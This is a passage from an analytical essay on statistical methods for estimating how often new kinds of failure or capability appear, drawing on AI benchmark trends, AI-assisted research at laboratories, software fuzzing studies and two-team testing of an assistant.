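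A log can fail the test even if the assistant has not changed, because reports may come in clusters. Suppose that whenever a kind appears exactly twice in the log, both reports arrive together because two customers ran into the same fault on the same day. Each pair is then about as likely to fall in the second half as in the first, and the expected split is about 40 and 20, nearly two standard deviations from the 45 and 15 expected in a random order. The staff could avoid this false alarm by shuffling whole clusters instead of single reports, if they can tell which reports belong together.

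Passing the test means little when the record is short. For example, the 14 agent incidents of 2026 fell into 11 kinds when sorted by detailed circumstances, and five incidents shared a kind with another. The strongest sign of rising novelty would be if all five were among the first seven incidents, which happens in about 1% of shuffles. The next strongest result, or one more extreme, occurs in about 17%, so the test would detect only the most extreme change.

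### Is progress speeding up?

A dated log of new AI abilities is hard to compile because it is hard to decide what counts as one. Researchers more often track overall performance. For example, METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model has a predicted 50% chance of success. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks and compared how fast the horizon had doubled under the old and new sets (METR, 2026).

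| Period | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, and doubling every 89 days means about 17 times. Some of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks, since the old set gives only about 10 times a year for the same recent period. METR had also measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR posts new measurements on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it reports correcting a statistical mistake in March. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of one doubling, which is too little to explain the difference between 89 and 196 days.

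The most recent horizons are much less certain. METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress even at the faster pace. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that call for judgement.

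The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, about 90% faster. Growth since then looks fairly steady. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch's more recent figure as 14 points a year since late 2024. The report also says that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

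None of these series counts new kinds of ability. A model's time horizon can double because it makes fewer mistakes on long, familiar programming tasks. A model could also gain an ability that no benchmark tests, and its scores would not change. Counting a model's first success on each task as a new kind wouldn't help. METR said in January that few of its 228 tasks were still beyond the latest models, so few first successes were left, however fast the models were improving. Adding tasks would have made more first successes possible.

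The series do show that test results from different models are not exchangeable. In METR's January table, the first version of GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, has one of 320 minutes. Nobody would have considered the reverse order equally probable, and even steady progress is enough to make the order matter.

A defender of novelty-sampling models might therefore treat each quarter's gain on Epoch's index, rather than each score, as a draw. If progress were steady, the gains might be exchangeable even though the scores are not. The increase in the index's growth from 8 to 15 points a year is evidence against this too, but it is weaker because there are few quarters to shuffle and because a search through many dates will find some apparent break by chance. A fair test would repeat the search on every shuffled series.

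### More draws, or a different source?

The number of new kinds per year can rise without violating the no-rise result, which is about the chance per draw. Suppose the company's 200 reports took a year to arrive, and it receives 2,000 the next year because the assistant has more users. The θ rule with the fitted value predicts about 65 new kinds in the second year, compared with 60 in the first, even though the chance that a report shows a new kind falls from 13% to 1.3% over the second year.

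Software vulnerabilities are a real example of more draws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. Many of the flaws were presumably in the software already, so the increase may mean only that searchers were finding them faster. Determining whether the AI searchers also found different kinds of flaw would require sorting the disclosures by kind and comparing the share of new kinds before and after the release. Even then, the result would depend partly on where the searchers chose to look.

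More frequent releases can similarly make capability scores seem to rise faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for this by filling in the values between record-setting releases, so that a period with many releases doesn't count for more, and its conclusions stay the same. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including the index and METR's horizon. The paper also compares eight types of curve by how well they predicted later results. The best overall was two separate trends, one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

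This suggests that the source changed, as if the company had replaced its assistant halfway through the log. It doesn't show which change caused the acceleration, because developers also began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by reward) at about the same time. The three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easier to apply because computers can check answers automatically. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate. The source may therefore have changed for some abilities and not others, although Epoch had only about a year of results on the fourth measure from before reasoning models.

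In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that much recent progress comes from adding tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, and not from larger models. He offers this as a reason for calm. He may be right about the cause, but giving a model new tools still changes the source.

Extra money is harder to classify. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration. That money buys more draws from the same source if it pays for more experiments of the usual sort, but it changes the source if it pays for a new training method. We would need records of the experiments to tell which happened, and laboratories rarely publish them.

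### AI that helps to build AI

If an AI system helps its developers build the next one, earlier draws can alter the source of later ones. The draws may still be exchangeable. In Zabell's urn with the black ball, every draw adds a ball, which changes the chances for the next draw, but the order of the draws carries no information. Suppose the urn starts with one black ball and nine balls of different known colours. The chance of a new colour is 10% on the first draw and about 9.1% (1/11) on the second, whatever the first draw was.

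Now suppose that each new colour makes further new colours easier to find. Whenever somebody draws the black ball, they return it with a ball of a new colour, as before, and also add ten more black balls. If the first draw is black, the chance of a new colour on the second rises to 11/21, or 52%; otherwise, it is 9.1%. The average before the first draw is

0.1 × 52.4% + 0.9 × 9.1% ≈ 13.4%.

The expected chance has risen from 10% to 13.4%, which no exchangeable source allows.

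Some evidence suggests that AI development now includes feedback of this sort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they depend on which tasks its researchers give the agents. If researchers learn what the agents are good at and assign more of it, the success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents.

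METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The main result, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If both figures are right, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without that assistance.

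However, the estimate depends heavily on how METR made the comparison. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. METR warns that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow and that the index covers easily checked tasks. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research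 but says it is hard to know by how much.

The impressions of Anthropic's staff are more dramatic but less useful. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up needn't speed up the whole company. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

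There is less evidence for a self-sustaining loop, in which AI systems keep improving their successors without human contributions. OpenAI says people are still central to its research, and its staff credit people with most of the key ideas behind its recent GPT-6 models. The agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. METR learned that AI at Anthropic also mainly assists researchers and does not yet do their work independently. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

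Naam also calculates that, in ordinary work inside the laboratories, AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. These results are evidence against the extrapolations, but they don't rule out feedback, since an agent that reliably saves a researcher 16 minutes many times a day may still speed up her work.

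The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a self-sustaining loop of recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less than a year away if the present trend continues. METR supports this view in part, having found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it also said that it was not confident in this finding and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

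A feedback loop can undermine exchangeability without being self-sustaining, and weak feedback may not show up as a rise in novelty. Suppose drawing the black ball adds only one extra black ball to the urn instead of ten. The expected chance of a new colour then falls from 10% on the first draw to about 9.8% on the second, so the process passes the no-rise test. But someone who assumed Zabell's original urn would forecast 9.1%, which is too low.

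## Can the model be repaired when the source changes?

A log that fails the shuffling test can still be useful. Statisticians have several ways to keep part of the exchangeability assumption and drop the rest, but each requires another assumption to replace the dropped part.

### Counting draws instead of years

The simplest remedy is to measure time in reports instead of years, so that a forecaster won't mistake a year with more reports for a change in the assistant. For the whole industry, the measure might be experiments, deployments or units of computing power.

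An increase in the number of reports can explain only a limited rise in new kinds. Suppose the company expects 400 reports next year instead of 200. Under exchangeability, the expected chance of a new kind never rises from one report to the next, so doubling the reports at most doubles the expected number of new kinds. With the fitted θ of 28.7, the expected number rises from 18 to 29. If it rises to 60 instead, the extra reports cannot be the whole explanation.

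The clock can work even for a source that keeps changing, if something keeps the source near a fixed starting point. Avestimehr and colleagues show this for systems that retrain on their own accepted results. In a simple version of their model, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of an accepted proof, relative to an undiscovered one, by e^η. If η is 0.1, a hundred rounds multiply the odds by about 22,000, and the system may never produce some valid proofs that it could once have reached. An anchored system also pulls each new generator back towards a fixed base distribution, with strength λ. If it starts from that distribution, the odds never shift by more than a factor of e^(η/λ), which is about 2.7 when λ is also 0.1. The rule that D discoveries require about D^α candidates can then still hold despite the retraining. If α is 2 and the cumulative number of candidates grows tenfold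 each year, total discoveries grow by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

AI developers also replace the base distribution when they adopt a new training method, and counting experiments does not correct for that. Forecasters should decide whether to measure progress per year, per experiment or per unit of computing power before they see the results, because almost any rising series looks steady in some unit. If they choose a unit other than time, they also need to forecast its use. For example, to convert a rate per unit of computing power into an annual rate, they must predict how much computing power developers will use each year.

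### Giving less weight to old reports

The staff could instead rely on recent reports. Suppose the log has the dates that failed the shuffling test, so that 24 kinds first appear in the first 100 reports and 36 in the second 100, and all 20 singletons are in the second 100. The last 100 reports then give an estimate of 20/100, or 20%, twice the estimate from the whole log.

The estimate from the window is more relevant but less precise. For the whole log, the approximate 95% interval that Chang and colleagues recommend extends 7.6 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If 28 kinds appear exactly twice within the window, its interval extends 17 points on either side, from 3% to 37%.

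To choose a window, the staff need some idea of how fast the assistant is changing. Suppose these changes raise the chance of a new kind by one percentage point every 20 reports. In a window of w reports, the average report is about w/2 reports old, so the estimate lags by about w/40 points. In the worst case, Good–Turing's typical sampling error is about 79/√w points. The last column combines the two errors as the square root of the sum of their squares.

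| Reports in the window | Sampling error | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 points | 1.3 points | 11.2 points |
| 100 | 7.9 points | 2.5 points | 8.2 points |
| 200 | 5.6 points | 5.0 points | 7.5 points |
| 400 | 3.9 points | 10.0 points | 10.7 points |

The best window here is about 170 reports, with a combined error of 7.4 points. If the assistant changes five times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 58 reports and the error rises to 12.6 points. The real error is larger because the staff would have to estimate the speed of change from the same log.

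They could also avoid a sharp cut-off by giving each report 2% less weight than the one after it, then taking the singletons' share of the total weight. The 200 reports then carry about as much information as 96 equally weighted ones, so this loses about as much precision as a window of 100.

Neither method can anticipate a change. After the first 100 reports, which contained no singletons, every window and every set of weights would have given 0%, as Good–Turing did.

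### Pooling within a generation

If the company knows when it replaced the assistant, it can group the reports by version. In 1938 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed partial exchangeability, under which the order of draws within a group doesn't matter but the group each draw came from does. The staff could shuffle the reports within each version but could not move a report from one version to the other. They could also group reports by type of system, such as coding agents and customer-service assistants. According to *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021), de Finetti regarded full exchangeability as a limiting case of a broader notion of analogy between events.

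*Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023) describes two extremes. If every group has the same distribution, the groups can be pooled without loss. If their distributions are independent, reports about one version don't help forecast another. A hierarchical prior covers the cases in between by treating each group's distribution as a variation on a common one.

An extension of Zabell's urn shows how this works. Each version of the assistant has its own urn with a black ball, and all versions share another urn. When a version draws its own black ball, it takes a colour from the shared urn, which then gains a ball of that colour. The shared urn also has its own black ball, with weight γ, which supplies colours that no version has had before.

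Suppose all 200 reports are about version 1 and the company is about to release version 2. The new version's urn holds only a black ball, so the colour of its first report must come from the shared urn. If version 1's reports drew from the shared urn L times, the chance that version 2's first report is of a new kind is γ/(γ + L). We can't observe L, but it must be between 60 (one draw for each kind) and 200 (one for each report). For each value of L, we can choose γ so that the expected number of kinds is 60.

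| Uses of the shared urn, L | γ | Chance that version 2's first report is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28.7 | 13% |
| 100 | 62 | 38% |
| 80 | 107 | 57% |
| 60 | no upper limit | 100% |

The first row is equivalent to complete pooling, and in the last row the two versions have no failures in common. All four rows fit the number of kinds in the log equally well. *Multivariate Species Sampling Models* (2025) plots the same quantity, the chance that the first draw from one population is new after n draws from another. For a version that does not exist yet, this chance depends mainly on how similar we assume the versions to be.

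Records from several past releases would help, because the staff could measure how many new kinds each one brought. But they would have to assume that the releases are exchangeable, and there are far fewer releases than reports. Suppose the company has released four upgrades and has no reason to think the fifth is special. Ignoring ties, there is a 1 in 5 chance that the fifth will bring more new kinds in its first 50 reports than any of the other four did. If the developer trained the fifth in a new way, the staff would have a reason to think it special and could no longer justify even that modest forecast.

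### Reports that come in clusters

Good–Turing can also fail when the source is stable but neighbouring reports resemble each other. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) study Markov sequences, in which the chances for each draw depend only on the previous one. In one example, each draw repeats the previous kind with probability 1 − p and is otherwise picked at random from a large set of equally common kinds.

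Suppose p is 10% and there are 1,000 kinds. A log of 200 reports would contain about 21 of them, so the missing mass is about 98%. But a singleton must differ from the reports on either side of it, which is rare in such a log, so f1/n averages only about 1%. Collecting more reports does not remove the error as long as the number of kinds remains much larger than the number of reports. (The 98% is the chance that a report arriving much later is of a new kind. For the very next report the chance is about 10%, because it will probably repeat the last one.)

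Pananjady and colleagues correct this by ignoring each report's neighbours. Their windowed Good–Turing estimate is the share of reports whose kind never appears outside a window around that report. Suppose the log has 20 kinds with two reports each, and each pair arrived one right after the other. Those 40 reports now count along with the 20 singletons, so the estimate rises from 20/200 (10%) to 60/200 (30%).

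The accuracy of this estimate depends on the mixing time T, roughly the number of draws before the starting point stops mattering. The researchers prove that the mean squared error shrinks like T/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, so a log of n reports is only about as informative as n/T independent draws. In the example with p at 10%, T is between 5 and 20, so 200 reports are about as informative as 10 to 40 independent draws. If T is greater than n, no estimator can guarantee a small error.

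The window must be longer than the mixing time, which the staff would rarely know. The proof does not cover windows chosen by looking at the data. The researchers also extend the method to the total probability of kinds seen at most a few times. But *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (2025) notes that these results do not guarantee a satisfactory estimate of the whole distribution. The company would need such an estimate to have coherent credences about old and new kinds.

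These results all assume that the source keeps returning to its earlier states. That may be reasonable for faults that come and go in one assistant, but not when a company permanently retires version 1 or an industry abandons an old training method.

### Treating growth modes as draws

When the source changes, a forecaster can treat each regime as one draw from a higher-level source that does not change. The economist Robin Hanson did this with economic history. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fitted 54 estimates of world output covering two million years with a series of modes, each with its own steady growth rate. For comparison, he added an earlier mode based on the growth of animal brains.

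| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | not available |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Hanson assumes that each speed-up is a draw from a fixed distribution. Applying the three past speed-ups to industry's doubling time gives a next mode in which the economy doubles every 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Three draws do not justify much precision, although he calls this "a remarkably precise estimate". If the next speed-up is exchangeable with the past three, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four. So even assuming another mode arrives, the chance that its speed-up falls between the smallest and largest of the past three is only 50%.

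The timing is even less certain. Hanson measures time by growth instead of years, assuming that modes last for similar numbers of doublings. This gives 1976, 1996 and 2072 as dates for the next transition, but the first two had already passed. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1900, it estimated industry's doubling time almost exactly but had industry becoming dominant in about 2060, compared with 2020 from the full data. In the abstract of his later version, Hanson claims only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

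The forecast also depends on how Hanson divides history into modes. His other model, a simple sum of four exponentials, fits almost as well but has an extra mode, beginning in 1730, that he finds hard to interpret. It gives a next doubling time of between 0.05 and 4 years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson acknowledges that, of the thousands of large changes in economic history, his approach treats no more than can be counted on "the fingers of one hand" as fundamental causes of a changed growth rate. Someone who classified the changes differently would have a different sample.

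In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, its author, Ben Garfinkel, suggests two other ways to read the record. There may have been three S-shaped curves, with growth slowing before each breakthrough, or irregular growth under a ceiling on the possible growth rate. He thinks the second is the most likely alternative to smooth acceleration. David Roodman, who has built a statistical model of long-run growth, objects in the same discussion that Hanson doesn't specify how random errors arise, which makes it hard to say how much better one way of dividing the record fits than another. He also points out that, by the same logic, yet another revolution would soon follow. On Hanson's figures, a mode that doubled every two weeks would complete nine doublings in about four months, and the next mode would double roughly every two hours.

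### A survey of sudden jumps

Technology offers more cases than economic growth. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive energy per unit of weight.

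The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 events. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly departed from the earlier trend, and 32% of the trends had at least one such jump. Neither of the AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, jumped by even ten years over the periods studied.

The 32% is not a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Many of the suggestions came from Facebook, Quora and personal contacts (AI Impacts, 2019). AI Impacts calls its result a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or four in 50 (8%).

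The number of jumps also depends on which trend the researchers expected to continue. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that British warships had up to eleven jumps in size if we expect linear or exponential growth, but none if we expect the accelerating curve they actually followed. Grace also acknowledges using her own judgement to decide which jumps were clear departures.

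Even with an agreed list of jumps, measuring their rate per data point instead of per year could change the forecast enormously. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, which implies about a 1% chance of one over ten years. It also found that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If researchers add ten data points a year to an AI trend, that rate implies about a 76% chance over ten years. The second estimate is probably far too high, since frequent measurements leave less time for progress between them, but the first includes centuries when technology changed much more slowly.

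Specific knowledge can be more useful than either rate. Grace notes that people watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. An unpowered missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to get that far, while the fastest earlier aircraft in AI Impacts' record flew at 288 knots. A large jump was therefore inevitable once rockets had enough range.

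### How far ahead can a repaired model forecast?

The repaired models work best before the source changes again. Suppose the company replaces its assistant at unpredictable times, on average once every 200 reports. There is then about a 90% chance that report 221 concerns the current version, and if it does, the θ rule gives an 11.5% chance of a new kind. If we assume nothing about the next version, the overall chance of a new kind is between about 10% and 20%. By report 401, there is only a 37% chance that the current version is still in use, and the overall chance of a new kind is between about 2% and 66%.

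Past releases can narrow that range. If the company estimates from them that 20% to 40% of a new version's reports will be of new kinds, the chance that report 401 is of a new kind lies between about 15% and 28%. The company could reasonably use this range to plan staffing through one upgrade, provided the upgrade resembles earlier ones. If the upgrade uses a new training method, the company has no comparable releases to pool, and the range returns to 2% to 66%.

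## What if people choose where to look?

Even if the company never updates its assistant, its 200 reports are not a random sample of the assistant's failures. Some come from testers who try particular tricks, and others from customers who noticed a mistake and complained. When a tester finds that the assistant invents refund policies, she will probably ask it more questions about refunds. The reports therefore depend on these choices as well as on the assistant.

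The best evidence about how choosing where to look affects novelty estimates comes from software fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of generated inputs and checks for errors. Fuzzing takes few enough resources that researchers can make an estimate, keep the tool running, and see whether the estimate was right, which nobody can do with public AI incidents.

### Program behaviours as species

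A fuzzer that runs for a week without finding an error has not proved that the program is safe. Some computer scientists argued that such a run justifies no confidence at all in the program's safety. Böhme (2018) disagreed in *STADS* and proposed treating software testing as the discovery of species. Each input is a draw, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether it crashes the program.

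If no input has caused a crash so far, any crash would be of a new kind, so f1/n is an estimated upper limit on the chance of a crash, as it is for a named new failure in the company's log. The true chance is usually much lower because most new paths are harmless.

Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths and the estimate was below 1 in a million. No input caused a crash, so these figures are also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause one.

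This argument requires the tool to detect any error that an input triggers. Böhme used a detector for memory errors, which would not detect that a program had silently returned the wrong answer. The argument also requires the inputs to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. The result covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files, and Böhme notes that all his statistical claims hold "only over AFL's search space". It is also a chance per fuzzer input, which may be very different from the chance per customer.

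The formula does well when the draws are random. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests it on a simulation of wartime code-breaking, where the kinds are three-letter keys. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had come up exactly once, so the formula put the chance that the next message would use a new key at 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that was not among the first 2,000.

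### When the search learns from its finds

However, AFL doesn't draw at random. It is a greybox fuzzer, which saves any input that reaches new code and alters the saved inputs to make more. This makes it much more effective than a blackbox fuzzer, which ignores its earlier results, but it also makes later draws depend on earlier ones. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias.

For example, suppose a program crashes only if a file begins with four particular characters, each of which has 256 possible values. A blackbox fuzzer that picks all four at random has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of causing the crash on each try. A greybox fuzzer instead replaces one randomly chosen character with a random value, and whenever this makes one more character right, counting from the start of the file, it saves the result and builds on it. Each step succeeds with probability 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in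 1,024, so the fuzzer needs about 4,100 inputs. The chance that its next input causes the crash rises from zero at the start to 1 in 1,024 once three characters are right.

Good–Turing underestimates the chance of a discovery here. Let an input's kind be the number of characters it has right, counting from the start. Once the fuzzer finds a new kind, it starts building on that input and produces the same kind again within a few inputs, so the kind is no longer a singleton. The estimate f1/n is therefore zero almost all the time, while the true chance of a new kind stays at 1 in 1,024.

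In 2018 Böhme thought the problem was manageable. He fuzzed six programs with AFL for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs. But in his libjpeg-turbo example, two estimates were already too low. Ten minutes into the run, the forecast was that AFL would reach 71.7% of the program's statements within another five minutes, but it reached 83.3%. After 24 hours, the estimate was that AFL had found about 98% of the paths it could ever find, which implies a total of about 5,200, but by the end of the week it had found 5,392.

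Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) were much more pessimistic. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, they found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing, because the chance of finding a specific error rises as the search goes on. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk falls to an acceptable level might need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

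### One input, a thousand singletons

The Good–Turing estimate can also be far too high when the kinds are small blocks of code instead of whole paths, because a single input then belongs to many kinds at once. The ratio f1/n then estimates the average number of new blocks the next input will reach, which can be much larger than the chance that it reaches any new block.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, explain this with an imaginary program. After 99 inputs, four blocks have come up only once, so there are four singletons and f1/n is 0.04. The hundredth input runs through a chain of about a thousand blocks. This raises the number of singletons to 1,021 and f1/n to 10.21, which can't be a probability. Their correction counts the inputs that contain at least one singleton, instead of the singletons themselves. Three of the 100 inputs do, so the corrected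 estimate is 3%.

They compared the two estimates on eight real programs, using blackbox fuzzing to avoid adaptive bias and repeating each 24-hour campaign 20 times. Good–Turing's average error was larger than the true value for seven of the eight programs, and for one it was 16 times as large. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The corrected estimate fell below that level after 7 minutes, and Good–Turing after nearly six hours. Over all the programs and thresholds, testers who relied on Good–Turing would waste about seven times as much time as those who used the corrected estimate.

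The corrected figure is still a poor estimate of the chance of finding a bug. In four programs with bugs that blackbox fuzzing could find within a day, the corrected figure's average error was 39 to 348 times the true chance, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for Good–Turing. Such a loose upper bound is safe to rely on, but it can make a nearly finished campaign look barely started.

Lee and Böhme then turned adaptive search back on and tested three estimators designed for it.

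| Estimator | Average error with greybox fuzzing |
|---|---|
| Reset | too low by a factor of about 2,600 |
| Mean local | too high by a factor of about 70 |
| Mean local, corrected for dependence | too high by a factor of about 33 |

The mean local method makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages them, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input. A saved input that the fuzzer has not yet altered gets an estimate of 50% for lack of evidence, which helps explain why the average is too high when the fuzzer keeps saving new inputs. For a safety decision, an estimate 33 times too high is better than one 2,600 times too low, but neither is much use as a credence.

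### Forecasting the rest of a search

A tester may care more about how fast new code will turn up next week than about the next input. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to forecast this rate despite adaptive bias. The method shuffles the inputs within each of many stretches of the campaign, then estimates the rate of new code from the shuffled data. The fuzzer's behavior changes little within a short stretch, so the shuffled data approximates blackbox fuzzing fairly well. A longer stretch provides more data but includes more change, as with the company's window of recent reports.

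They then plot these estimates against time on logarithmic axes and extend the straight line that appears. If the rate fell from 80 new branches an hour at hour 10 of the campaign to 40 at hour 20, they would predict 20 an hour at hour 40.

For four of the five programs tested, the error was at least ten times smaller than the standard ecological method's, including in forecasts up to three times as long as the campaign so far. This is one of the better results for predicting a search that learns. But the researchers observed the straight line in fuzzing and did not derive it, and it amounts to the same kind of power law that Eriksson assumed for rare kinds. The pattern would need to be tested again before anyone applied it to people who look for failures in AI systems.

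A simpler proposal is to wait until the number of kinds seen once equals the number seen twice. Some researchers think that by then learning from finds no longer matters much, and that there are at most as many unseen kinds as kinds seen once. The company's log meets the condition, with 20 of each, so if they are right it would have at most 20 kinds of failure left to find.

That conclusion is not safe, because the proof assumes that all kinds are equally common, but a third of the kinds in the log have seven reports each. If the assistant also had 1,000 kinds of failure that each accounted for one report in a million, 200 reports would contain only 0.2 such failures on average, so the log would probably look the same. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues acknowledge that someone could construct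 exceptions and ask whether they matter in practice. In February 2026, before they had results, they published a plan to compare fuzzers with and without learning, and to use artificial programs in which they know how much code is reachable.

### Two teams and their overlap

The company could also check its search by sending in a second team. Ecologists do something similar when they mark the animals they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in the next catch.

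Suppose two teams test the assistant separately and each finds 30 kinds of failure. If 3 kinds are on both lists, the first team found 10% of what the second team found. If it also found 10% of all kinds, there are 30 × 30/3 = 300 in total. The teams have found 57 different kinds between them, so about 243 remain. If 27 kinds are on both lists instead, the same calculation gives a total of 30 × 30/27, or about 33. The teams have found 33 different kinds in that case, so they seem to have finished.

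The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a kind the first team found than any other kind. This assumption fails when the teams share habits. Suppose the assistant has 300 kinds of failure, but both teams took the same training course and try only prompts that can reveal the same 33. If each team finds 30 of those, the expected overlap is 30 × 30/33, or about 27. The company would conclude that it had found every kind when 267 were still undiscovered.

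The estimate can be far too low even when the teams' habits are less strict. Suppose 30 of the 300 kinds lie where both teams usually look. Each team has a 90% chance of finding each of those 30, and a 1 in 90 chance of finding each of the other 270. Each team still finds 30 kinds on average, but the expected overlap is about 24, and the estimated total is about 37.

Teams with very different specialities cause the opposite error. If one tests mainly medical questions and the other mainly computer code, the overlap may be only 3 because they looked in different places, and the true total could be as low as 57. So a large overlap is much better evidence that few failures remain unfound when the teams used different methods. Two AI companies that test their models with the same published list of attacks will find many of the same failures, however many others they both miss.

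### Old flaws in heavily tested software

In April 2026 Anthropic provided a real example of a search by a different method. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the company's new model found a flaw in FFmpeg, a program that most services use to handle video. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg so heavily that there are whole papers on how to do it.

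FFmpeg numbers the parts, or slices, of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mark positions that belong to no slice. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame. If somebody builds a frame with 65,536 of them, one real slice gets the number 65,535, and FFmpeg treats that slice as empty space and writes data where it shouldn't. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg's developers thanked the company for sending working fixes. The flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

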